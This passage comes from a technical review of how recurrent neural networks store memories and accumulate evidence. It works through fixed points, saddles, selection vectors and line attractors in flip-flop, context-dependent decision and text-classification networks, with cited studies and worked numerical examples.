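3. Count the unstable directions, which are those whose eigenvalues have magnitude above 1 (in continuous time, a positive real part). A fixed point with both stable and unstable directions is a saddle.
4. Start the network slightly to each side of every saddle, along its unstable direction, and record where it ends up.

The one-unit network from the first section, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), is a one-bit version of this memory. Its two memories are the stable points near ±0.96. Starting from 0.1, the network moves up to 0.96, but minimising q in small downhill steps from the same point leads to the unstable point at 0. The search reaches 0 from any start between about −0.44 and 0.44, so it can find a state that the network itself would never settle in.

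The example also shows how large a pulse must be to flip a memory. With an input, the update is h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)). At the negative memory, 2h is about −1.915, so a pulse that lasts one step must exceed about 1.915 to bring the state above zero. A pulse of 1.90 brings it to about −0.015. The distance from zero then roughly doubles at each step at first, and after about nine steps the state is back near −0.96. A pulse of 1.93 brings the state to about +0.015, and the memory flips. A weaker pulse can also flip the memory if it lasts longer. For example, a pulse of 1 must last at least three steps.

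States in the same basin can respond differently to the same input, so they are not necessarily predictively equivalent. Without further input, states 0.1 and 0.96 both lead to the positive memory, but a one-step pulse of −1 flips only the network at 0.1.

### The 26 fixed points of the trained network

Three separate copies of the one-unit network would make a three-bit memory. Each unit has three fixed points, so together they have 27. Eight of these, with every unit near ±0.96, are stable and form the corners of a cube. Each unit at zero adds one unstable direction, so the midpoints of the cube's 12 edges and 6 faces are saddles, and its centre is unstable in all three directions.

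Sussillo and Barak set the inputs to zero and minimised q, starting from 600 states drawn from transitions between memories. They found 26 fixed points.

| Unstable directions | Three separate units | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | none found |
| 3 | 1 | none found |
| 4 | not possible | 2 |

The eight stable points were the eight memories. When the network started just beside a saddle with one unstable direction, it moved to one of two memories, depending on which side it started on. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, and a designer would have had no reason to include the extra ones. The two points with four unstable directions had no obvious use.

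To test whether the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak examined one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle before it fell back, until a slightly larger one carried it over to the new memory. This matches the behaviour of the one-unit network around 1.915. This test is better evidence than a plot of the fixed points because it shows how the network responds to pulse sizes that the task never includes.

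### Borders between memories

A saddle is only one point on the border between two basins. In the network of three separate units, the states that lead to the saddle at (0, 0.96, 0.96) are those in which the first unit is exactly zero and the other two are positive. These states form a quarter of a plane, which is the border between the basins of (0.96, 0.96, 0.96) and (−0.96, 0.96, 0.96). The set of states that lead to a saddle is called its stable manifold. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle et al., 2025) describes how such manifolds separate basins in systems with several attractors. If a decision region contains all the states that end at the same memory, these manifolds are its borders.

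In a network of 1,000 units, such a border has 999 dimensions and can curve, but the Jacobian gives only its orientation at the saddle. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) shows why the border's shape elsewhere matters, using a three-unit network that stores two bits. Pushing the network's state straight toward another memory's attractor did not change the stored memory, but a push of the same size toward a nearby part of the border did.

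To locate the border, they train a second network to compute a function ψ that grows exponentially along every trajectory, so that ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0))e^(λt) for some positive λ. The function is zero on the border, where states never reach an attractor. For the equation dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable points at ±1 and an unstable point at 0, one such function is x/√|1 − x²|. It is zero at the unstable point and grows without limit toward the stable ones. In a 64-unit network trained on a one-bit flip-flop, the zeros of the learned function closely matched the border the researchers found by simulation. They do not guarantee that a small error in ψ means a small error in the border's position.

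Networks of ReLU units allow a more exact construction because they are linear within each region of state space where the same units stay active. The eigenvectors of the Jacobian at a saddle therefore give the border exactly within the saddle's region. Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm extends the border into neighbouring regions by running sample points backward in time, which requires a network whose update can be inverted.

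### The same fixed points in thousands of networks

Sussillo and Barak analysed a single network on this task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues asked how much the results of such an analysis depend on the choice of network. They used 96 combinations of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. For each of three tasks, including the flip-flop, they trained 30 networks per combination with different random seeds, or 2,880 networks per task.

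They compared the networks in two ways. For the geometric comparison, they ran two networks on the same inputs and looked for linear maps that made their activations correlate as strongly as possible. By this measure, the flip-flop networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

For the topological comparison, the researchers drew each network as a graph with its fixed points as nodes, ignoring the shape of the trajectories. They started the network 100 times near each fixed point and set the strength of its connection to every other fixed point to the proportion of runs that ended up there. These graphs varied far less between architectures. A typical network had eight stable points, plus saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. Three separate tanh units have the same kinds of fixed point.

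The method could compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded any network that didn't have the most common number. This removed some of the networks whose topology differed most, which probably makes the remaining graphs look more alike. However, more than 90 percent of the networks had the same number of fixed points, which is itself substantial evidence of a common solution.

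A more serious problem with the geometric measure is that a high similarity score can reflect the activation function rather than a shared method of solving the task. On a task in which a context signal selects one of two inputs, trained and untrained ReLU networks scored as more similar to each other, on average, than either did to tanh networks. Clusters in Kolen's untrained networks similarly reflected the architecture.

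### How far solutions can differ

Later researchers use the term "solution degeneracy" for internal differences between networks that perform the same task equally well. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured it in 3,400 networks on four tasks, again including the flip-flop. They stopped training at a fixed error level for each task. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to predict the next step of each network's activity, then measured how much two networks' rules differed after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They also compared the networks' weights and measured how much their errors varied under conditions outside training, usually trials twice as long.

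Networks trained on a version of the task with more channels had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Larger networks were more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour when the researchers held constant how strongly training reshaped the internal activity. When training reshaped this activity more, the dynamics became more alike, but errors on the changed tests varied more between networks. Networks with similar dynamics on familiar trials can therefore behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

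These distances show which conditions make solutions more alike, but not whether two networks use different mechanisms. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), Elia Turner, Kabir Dabholkar and Omri Barak looked for distinct mechanisms. They could sort the solutions to each task into a handful of types, and by testing how the networks extrapolated, they found differences that did not show in the networks' activity alone. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise describes networks that learned different mechanisms for switching between rhythms, even when trained on the same task with the same loss function.

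In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found solutions to the flip-flop task without the eight stable points. They first trained 40 networks in the ordinary way, with different random seeds and initial weights. A linear map could predict the activity of any of these networks from that of any other, and the one they chose as a reference had the eight stable points at the corners of a cube. They then trained another network with a penalty whenever its activity could predict the reference network's activity outside the readout directions. Finally, they trained one more network that had to differ from both the reference and the first alternative.

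The second network had no fixed point that stabilised any of the eight outputs. Its state oscillated around groups of unstable fixed points. The third had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none was stable. Both networks performed the task with small, visible errors in their outputs, and the third was moderately better than ordinary networks when the inputs were very noisy.

The task therefore does not require stable fixed points, although ordinary training strongly favours them. This result is compatible with Casey's theorem about robust networks, because the separate attractors the theorem requires may be cycles. An analyst who finds the cube in one network has good reason to expect it in another network trained the same way, but much less reason to expect it in a brain or in a network trained with a different objective.

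A network can also hold a memory temporarily without a separate attractor for it. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that had to reproduce the size of a pulse after a fixed delay. When they minimised the weights, the network kept the value in a single, slowly decaying direction. When they minimised total activity, the network passed the value through a series of directions and amplified it so that it reached the readout at the right time. In the low-activity networks, the directions with the most variance were not the ones that most influenced the output. The only exact fixed point in both designs is the zero state, so their fixed points cannot distinguish them.

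### Inputs, slow points and missed solutions

Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero when they minimised q, so the fixed points they found describe the flip-flop network only between pulses. During a pulse, the network follows a different update rule with different fixed points. In the one-unit network, a constant input above about 0.533 removes both the negative memory and the unstable point. With an input of 1, the only fixed point is near 0.995, and every state moves toward it. Once the pulse ends, the old border at zero determines where the state goes.

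If a task has a constant input, the search for fixed points can include it. Sussillo and Barak did this for a network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a different constant input. They found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, and its eigenvalues predicted the frequency well even though the trajectory stayed far from the point. If the input changes at every step, there may be no constant value that describes the network's normal operation. Sussillo and Barak left such inputs for future work.

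Some solutions of the search are not fixed points, because q can have a local minimum above zero, where the state moves slowly but does not stop. Sussillo and Barak call such a place the "ghost" of a fixed point. With a constant input of 0.54, the one-unit network has no fixed point among the negative states, but near −0.711 the state moves by only about 0.0036 per step. Starting from the old negative memory, it takes about 40 steps to cross zero. On a ten-step task, this ghost would serve as a memory almost as well as a real fixed point.

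A network that had to output the average of the last two pulses needed to store two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional surface of many slow points, which contained only two true fixed points. Tracing the drift along this surface required running the network for 1,000 seconds, whereas a normal trial took about 30.

The number of fixed points an analyst reports can therefore depend on the speed below which they count a point. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) set this threshold at 0.000001. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023), which covers a flip-flop task with pulses of variable size, set it at 0.01 and described the results as fixed or slow points. The appropriate threshold depends on how long the network has to hold a memory.

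The search can also miss fixed points, since each run finds at most one. The 2022 study of chaotic networks repeated the search until further runs found few new points, then estimated the total from how the number of distinct points grew with the number of runs. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) presents a method guaranteed to find every fixed point in a restricted class of piecewise-linear networks. An approximate method failed to find all 17 fixed points of a 128-unit network.

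The Poincaré–Hopf theorem can show that a list of fixed points is incomplete. In a continuous-time network whose activity cannot grow without limit, the fixed points with an even number of unstable directions must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one, apart from borderline cases. A continuous-time version of the three separate units satisfies this rule, with 14 even points and 13 odd ones. The 26 points that Sussillo and Barak found include 10 even points and 16 odd ones, so their network must have at least seven more. The 26 points are therefore not a complete description of the network's dynamics, and a large disturbance could take it into a region they did not map. The missing points do not undermine their account of how the network switches memories, because they searched near the states that it visits during the task.

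## Context-dependent decisions and mechanisms that look alike

Fixed points explain how the flip-flop network keeps a memory and how a pulse changes it, but they explain less when a network must respond to an input in one context and ignore it in another. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) studied such a task in two monkeys and in a trained recurrent network. On each trial, the monkey saw a cloud of moving red and green dots, and a cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Both features varied at random from trial to trial, so motion could favour one target while colour favoured the other.

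A common hypothesis was that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the area that makes the decision. To test this, the researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which mix the activity of several neurons, in and around a frontal area that helps select eye movements. They made most recordings in separate sessions and combined the average responses into one state trajectory for each type of trial. They then used linear regression to find axes in the state space for choice, motion, colour and context.

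During a trial, the state moved along the choice axis toward the eventual answer. Evidence also pushed it sideways, along the motion or colour axis, and stronger evidence pushed it farther. Irrelevant evidence pushed it almost as far as relevant evidence. Strong irrelevant motion moved the state farther than relevant motion of medium strength, although only the relevant motion had much effect on the monkey's choice. Filtering alone could not explain this. The second monkey's colour signal was ambiguous because it closely resembled the signal for choice.

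### The selection vector

The network received noisy motion and colour inputs and a context signal, and it had to end each trial with an output of +1 or −1. Its trajectories resembled the monkeys', except that the sideways displacement lasted until the stimulus ended instead of fading earlier. In each context, with the sensory inputs off, the network had an approximate line attractor, a row of nearly stable fixed points along the choice axis. The state can rest almost anywhere on this row, so its position can store a running total of evidence. A stable fixed point at each end of the row corresponded to one of the two choices.

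Mante and colleagues then started the network on one of these lines and gave it brief pulses of evidence. At first, a motion pulse moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state settled back onto the line, it moved farther in the same direction if motion was relevant, but returned almost to its starting point if not.

This follows from the Jacobian at a fixed point on the line. In discrete time, one of its eigenvalues is about 1 and the others are smaller in magnitude. The right eigenvector ρ for that eigenvalue points along the line, and the left eigenvector s is the selection vector. Each step preserves the dot product of s with the state's displacement from the fixed point, while the components along the other right eigenvectors decay. If s is scaled so that s·ρ = 1, a pulse that displaces the state by b eventually moves it along the line by (s·b)ρ.

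In a two-unit example, the line attractor consists of all states in which the units are equal, so ρ = (1, 1). In the motion context, the first unit keeps its value and the second moves halfway toward the first at each step. A motion pulse puts the state at (1, 0), from which it moves to (1, 0.5), then (1, 0.75), and on toward (1, 1). Here s = (1, 0) and s·b = 1. In the colour context, the units swap roles, so s = (0, 1) and s·b = 0. The same pulse shrinks to (0.5, 0), then (0.25, 0), and on toward (0, 0). The pulse is equally visible at first in both contexts, but it changes the running total only in the motion context.

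A trained network's weights stay fixed between trials, but the context signal can move a unit to a steeper or flatter part of its activation function, which changes how strongly the unit responds to small inputs. The same weights can therefore give different Jacobians in the two contexts. In the network that Mante and colleagues trained, the selection vector pointed along the relevant input and was orthogonal to the irrelevant one at every fixed point on both lines.

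This way of selecting evidence does not depend on a line attractor. A network trained only on strong evidence without noise developed a saddle between two stable points, because the task required little adding up of evidence over time. The network still selected inputs by their dot product with a context-dependent selection vector.

### Three changes with the same result

Context can also turn s·b from 1 to 0 by changing the input direction. If s stays at (1, 0) and b changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the pulse again leaves no lasting effect. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed that the difference between contexts always splits into two terms:

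Δ(s·b) = Δs·b̄ + s̄·Δb

Here Δ denotes the difference between the relevant and irrelevant contexts, and a bar denotes the average over both. Δb splits further into a part orthogonal to the line and a part parallel to it. If the line has the same direction in both contexts, every network that solves the task with a line attractor uses one of these three changes or a mixture of them. The table shows a pure case of each in the two-unit network. The gap is the difference in the state's position along the line between the two contexts, with position measured as the average of the two units.

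| What context changes | Relevant context | Irrelevant context | Gap just after the pulse | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | s = (1, 0), b = (1, 0) | s = (0, 1), b = (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Input, orthogonal to the line | s = (1, 0), b = (1, 0) | s = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Input, parallel to the line | s = (1, 0), b = (1, 0) | s = (1, 0), b = (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The choice of state variable can determine whether an analyst attributes a difference to s or to b. Each unit can be described by the total input it receives or by the output of its activation function. Sensory evidence adds to the total input through fixed weights, so if the state variable is the input, b cannot change with context and any difference must appear in s. If the state variable is the output, the effect of the evidence is multiplied by the slope of the activation function, which context can change.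 The product s·b is the same in both descriptions because the slope can be counted as part of either factor. Mante and colleagues used total input, so their analysis could find changes only in the selection vector s. Pagan's team, which included Mante and Sussillo, later pointed this out.

The team then trained 1,000 networks of 100 units each and analysed them using the second description. Most still relied mainly on changes in the selection vector, so the original conclusion held for networks trained in the usual way. To test whether the task requires this solution, the researchers replaced only the weights that carry sensory evidence in trained networks. This changed b but not the lines or selection vectors, because the researchers had located the fixed points with that evidence switched off. They could therefore build a network with any mixture of the three changes. These networks all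 performed the task, and their average trajectories on the regression axes looked much like those of the animals.

The trajectories therefore do not identify the mechanism. Training may also reach only some of the solutions that work, so the agreement that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found between trained networks does not show that a task has only one solution.

A network's weights can rule out some mixtures. If the recurrent weight matrix has rank one, it is the product of a column m and a row n. In the second description, the selection vector then always points along n, whatever the slopes of the activation functions, so context can change only the input. Pagan and colleagues note that the selection vector can change only if the matrix has rank two or more.

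### Using pulses to tell mechanisms apart

Measuring the gap between contexts over time can separate some of the mechanisms in the table. If context changes the input parallel to the line, the gap is 1 immediately after the pulse and stays there. In the other two cases, it starts at 0 and grows to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the next three steps. Pagan and colleagues confirmed in their constructed networks that the slope of this gap over time shows how much a network relies on the parallel change.

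They then applied the test to rats that had to judge either the location or the pitch of a rapid series of sounds. The sounds came at random but precisely known times, so the researchers could estimate the effect of a single sound from recordings of 3,495 neurons in seven rats. The slopes varied widely between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat, although all the rats performed well.

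The theory also predicts how the timing of a pulse affects behaviour. If the gap takes time to grow, a pulse just before the decision should influence the choice about equally in both contexts, while an earlier pulse should matter much more when it is relevant. If the gap appears at once, timing should make little difference. The researchers estimated the neural slopes from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural slopes from pulses in the second half. As predicted, the two were negatively correlated (r = −0.73). Because the measurements came from different pulses, the correlation is much better evidence for the theory than a resemblance between trajectories.

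The test cannot distinguish a change in the selection vector from an input change orthogonal to the line. In the two-unit network, both changes produce the same position along the line at every step. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found a similar ambiguity in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, where they fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys. A model with context-dependent recurrent dynamics and a model with slightly different inputs in each context performed equally well. Separating the two mechanisms requires an estimate of s in each context, which Pagan and colleagues could not obtain from their rats. In an artificial network, an analyst can calculate s from the Jacobian.

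### Latent circuits and irrelevant evidence

The regression analysis of the monkey recordings suggested that irrelevant evidence remained strong in the state. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) likewise found that prefrontal cortex encodes both relevant and irrelevant evidence. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) reached a different conclusion using a method that also models how the task variables affect one another.

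Their method describes the activity y of a large network as y = Qx, where x is the activity of a small recurrent circuit and the matrix Q spreads each node's activity across many units. The circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The researchers fitted Q and the circuit's connections together so that the circuit reproduced the recorded activity and performed the task.

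They first applied the method to trained networks of 50 units. In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. The circuit accounted for 96 percent of the variance in a network's activity on test data. If the circuit is accurate, its connections should also approximately equal QᵀWQ, where W is the large network's recurrent weight matrix. The correlation between the two was 0.89, even though the fit had used only the network's activity and outputs.

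Langdon and Engel also tested whether the inhibition mattered. In the small circuit, weakening the connections from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made colour influence choices when it was irrelevant. The corresponding change to the large network's weights had a similar effect. They then repeated the fitting for 200 trained networks. The solutions formed three clusters, which differed in how evenly they treated the left and right stimuli, but all three used inhibition to suppress irrelevant evidence.

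Irrelevant evidence was nevertheless easy to decode from these networks. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to recover the strength of motion. Along the decoder's axis, the motion signal was about equally strong in both contexts, whereas along the circuit's motion axis it was suppressed when motion was irrelevant. Pushing the state along the decoder's axis hardly affected the network's choices, but an equally strong push along the circuit's axis shifted them as extra motion evidence would. The decoder's axis therefore carried information about motion but had little causal role in the decision.

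The latent circuit also showed suppression of irrelevant evidence in Mante and colleagues' recordings. When Langdon and Engel fixed the circuit's recurrent connections at zero, so that its variables could no longer affect one another, they found axes with much less suppression, as the regression analyses had. The same recordings therefore contain both kinds of axis. As evidence for the axes with more suppression, Langdon and Engel note that suppression was weaker on error trials in which the two features favoured opposite choices. This is suggestive, but they could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons along each axis to test which one drives behaviour. The circuit's axes also accounted for only 11 percent of the variance in one monkey's neural activity and 7 percent in the other's.

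Suppression by inhibition is compatible with a selection vector. Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their networks and regard it as a description of the inhibitory circuit near a fixed point. Pagan and colleagues instead classify an idealised version of the circuit as an input change orthogonal to the line. The choice of state variable can reconcile these accounts. Inhibition that silences a sensory unit reduces the slope of its activation function to zero, and that choice determines whether the slope counts as part of the selection vector or the input.

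### Models fitted to part of a system

Neuroscientists often train a model network to reproduce recorded activity and then look for attractors in the model. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on simulated circuits with known mechanisms. Two of the circuits added up an input over time, one with a line attractor and the other with a feedforward chain, which passes a signal from one pattern of activity to the next until it leaves the chain. The chain has no line attractor, and all the eigenvalues of its recurrent weight matrix are zero.

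The researchers recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five internal dimensions to each recording. Both models closely matched the recorded activity and appeared to have a line attractor. An existing test takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a model's two longest time constants and treats a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern in each took more than 64 times as long to decay as the next slowest.

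The chain can hold a signal for a long time because it has many links. A small model has too few dimensions to copy those links, so it can reproduce the slow activity only with a pattern that sustains itself. For example, if a recorded neuron receives a slowly changing signal from an unrecorded one, the fitted model represents this signal as the recorded neuron's own feedback. In nonlinear networks, the same kind of error can produce stable fixed points and cycles that the original system lacks.

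Researchers can avoid this mistake in an artificial network because they can record every unit. They still risk it when they summarise a large network with a much smaller model, as the latent circuit method does. Langdon and Engel checked their small circuit by changing the full network's weights, which is a strong safeguard, but they could not run such a check on the monkeys.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that when very few neurons are recorded, reconstructions of a system's internal variables can differ widely from the true values, even in an idealised case where the equations are known. Even when the state is recovered, the inferred mechanism may be wrong. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) makes this point about models trained on the current and voltage of a standard mathematical neuron, with its other variables hidden.

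Information about a system's wiring can help identify its mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares models fitted to a simulated zebrafish circuit. An unconstrained model largely failed to capture the input from one group of neurons to another and replaced it with false feedback within the receiving group. A second model, which was given the connections that existed between the groups but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of signs and strengths. After being pushed into an extreme state, the unconstrained model oscillated, unlike the simulated circuit, while the second model closely followed the circuit's return to normal.

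## Evidence accumulation in text classifiers

The designers of the flip-flop and context tasks knew in advance which variables a network had to store, but nobody specifies how each word should change a text classifier's state. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to label reviews as positive or negative, then searched for fixed points to find out how the networks classified them.

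They used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each dataset they trained a standard recurrent network and three designs with gates, the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network. Gates control how much of its old value each unit keeps.

### A line of slow points

In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the state. The states of untrained LSTMs spread over many more directions on the same reviews, so the architecture alone does not explain the pattern. A search with the input set to zero found about 500 points where the state barely moved. These points lay along a single curve, roughly parallel to the direction in which the readout measures sentiment.

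The network's state starts each review near the middle of this curve. Words such as "great" push it toward the positive end and words such as "horrible" toward the negative end, while neutral words hardly move it. The curve is an approximate line attractor, like the one in Mante and colleagues' network, and the position along it acts as a running total of sentiment. The researchers found a similar structure across architectures and datasets, although the standard network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

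Two Jacobians describe how a word changes the total: the recurrent Jacobian J_rec, for changes in the present state, and the input Jacobian J_inp, for changes in the input. Near a point on the line, a word x that comes k tokens before the end of the review changes the final state by about J_recᵏ J_inp x. The part of this change that lies along the line is

λᵏ (s·J_inp x) ρ

where ρ is the direction of the line, s is the selection vector from the previous section and λ is the eigenvalue that belongs to both. The product s·J_inp x had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral ones.

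The eigenvalue determines how long the network remembers a word. A disturbance shrinks to about 37 percent of its size after τ = 1/|ln|λ|| tokens. For λ = 0.99, the logarithm is about −0.01005, so τ is about 100 tokens. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, and small differences in λ matter a great deal over that length:

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in tokens | Share of a word's effect left after 175 tokens |
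|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17 percent |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84 percent |

In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens and the next two had roughly 100. The network could therefore carry evidence from the first sentence of a typical review to the end.

### Comparison with a word count

A bag-of-words model gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. The line attractor reduces to such a model if λ is exactly 1 and J_inp is the same everywhere on the line. The output is then a constant b plus the sum of (w·ρ)(s·J_inp x) over all words, where w is the vector of readout weights and each word's term is a fixed number. An ideal line attractor therefore gives the same final answers as some bag-of-words model. The line attractor model also describes what happens during reading, and it predicts that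 a run of neutral words will leave the total unchanged.

The accuracies fit this account. On IMDB, a bag-of-words model scored 88.5 percent, slightly higher than any of the four networks. On the Stanford sentences, it scored 79.7 percent and the best network scored 80.3. The gated networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp, where they scored 95.1 to 95.8 percent and the bag-of-words model scored 93.4.

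Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested how well the linear approximation around the line predicts the full LSTM. Given the LSTM's true state, the approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10 percent of the state's size. This is a lenient measure, because a state that moves little at each step is easy to predict. Over a whole review the errors accumulated, and the linearised network classified much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, so the task itself can be done almost linearly.

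Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, questioned whether the network keeps only one running total of evidence. They fitted a single matrix to predict each state of an IMDB-trained GRU from the previous state, and found four eigenvalues with magnitudes above 0.99. They attributed one pair of the corresponding directions to positive words and the other pair to negative words. The predicted states led to the same classification as the network's own states more than 99 percent of the time. However, each prediction started from the true previous state, so agreement could be high simply because the state changes little at each step. They also padded the reviews to 1,000 tokens, and some of the four directions may reflect the padding.

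### How "not" changes later words

A running total of each word's sentiment cannot explain why "not bad" is mild praise. When researchers shuffled the words in each Yelp review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percent, to near the bag-of-words level. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) attributed the GRU's advantage on unshuffled text to movements of its hidden state away from the line attractor.

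Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, and the state takes about 5 to 10 tokens to return. While it is off the line, the input Jacobian is different, so the next words have different effects. The researchers measured this difference for the 10,000 most common words and found that it was large for "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and for less obvious words such as "two" and "worst". Nearly all the movement off the line lay in a plane, with negating words on one side and intensifying words on the other. Movement in the plane's two main directions faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

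A word's weight is approximately its usual weight plus a correction proportional to the state's distance from the line. Suppose "bad" usually has a weight of −1, and the correction just after "not" is +1.5. In "not bad", the weight of "bad" is then +0.5. If three other words separate "not" and "bad", and the distance decays with a time constant of 4.3 tokens, about half the correction remains and the weight is about −0.25. Three such correction terms reproduced 98 percent of the variation in the input Jacobian after modifying words.

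Adding fading corrections of this kind to a bag-of-words model raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 percent, compared with 95.84 percent for the GRU. This closed about 90 percent of the gap between the two models, and the improved model was still simple enough to inspect.

The researchers also removed the state's component in the three main modifier directions at every token. The network still added up positive and negative words, but it treated "not awesome" much like "awesome", and its accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the network uses the modifier directions to process context.

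The analysis also implied that words at the beginning of a review should count for more, which would not follow from a word count. The network's learned starting state is far from the line, in a position that affects words much as "extremely" does. Removing the starting state's component in the modifier plane had a real but tiny effect, reducing the number of correct answers on the test set by 68, or 0.17 percent, while removing a random plane had no effect.

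### More than two classes

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* that a network needs to keep only two totals, rather than three, to sort news articles into sports, business and world affairs. The output layer turns the class scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Counts of (5, 3, 3) and (7, 5, 5) therefore give the same answer, whatever words follow, which makes them predictively equivalent in the terms of the first section.

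For N separate classes, the slow points formed a shape with N − 1 dimensions and a corner for each class, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four. In artificial languages with up to ten classes, N − 1 dimensions captured more than 95 percent of the variance.

The arrangement of the slow points depended on the kind of label. When a text could have either, both or neither of two emotion labels, the network kept a separate total for each label and its slow points formed a square. Networks that predicted star ratings accumulated evidence in a plane whose two dimensions corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity. In that plane, "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for a middling rating.

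Aitken and colleagues predicted the number of dimensions from the training data. They made a table of how often each word appeared in each class and calculated how many dimensions the table needed. This is good evidence that the geometry reflects the task, because the calculation does not use the network's activations.

The geometry also depends on the training settings. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the star-rating plane to a line and then to a point, and accuracy dropped each time. When only a point remained, no direction kept information for the length of a review, yet the networks still did better than chance, which the researchers could not explain. They also could not tell whether any of the slow points were exact fixed points.

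### A graded variable or a decision region

When the penalty reduced the plane to a line, the readout divided the line into five sections, one for each star rating. The state's position on the line is graded, and the section it falls in determines the answer. These sections are decision regions, with no separate attractors to hold the state in each one.

Two equations from *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) show why the distinction matters. On an ideal line attractor, the position x does not change without input, so dx/dt = 0. In a system with two stable choices,

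dx/dt = −0.6x³ + 2x + 0.1

The two-choice system has stable points near −1.80 and 1.85, separated by an unstable point near −0.05. Suppose evidence has moved x to either 0.5 or 1.5. On the line, x stays there, and a later push of −1 moves it to −0.5 or 0.5, so the answer changes only if x was at 0.5. In the two-choice system, x settles near 1.85 in both cases, so it no longer reflects how strong the evidence was. The same push then moves x to about 0.85, but it returns to 1.85 and the answer stays the same.

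Studies of intent detection, the task of identifying what a user wants from a request, describe regions of this kind. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained small recurrent networks on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. As a network read a request, its state moved from the starting point toward one of seven outer clusters. The centre of each cluster lay in almost the same direction as the readout weights for its intent. The trajectories often occupied fewer than the six dimensions that Aitken and colleagues' rule predicts, with no loss of accuracy.

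The researchers analysed the fixed points of four networks and found only three to five stable points in each, fewer than one for each of the seven intents. If the search found every attractor, a network with three stable points that kept running without input could settle in at most three places, so it could not preserve all seven answers. It does not need to preserve them, because the readout uses only the state after the last word. The intent regions therefore need not be basins of attraction.

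A follow-up paper, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), applies the method to ATIS, a set of airline enquiries, 74 percent of which ask about flights. It measures two properties of each intent, separation and alignment. Separation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when an intent's final states lie close together and far from other clusters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the cluster's centre and the readout weights. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of cases the network found.

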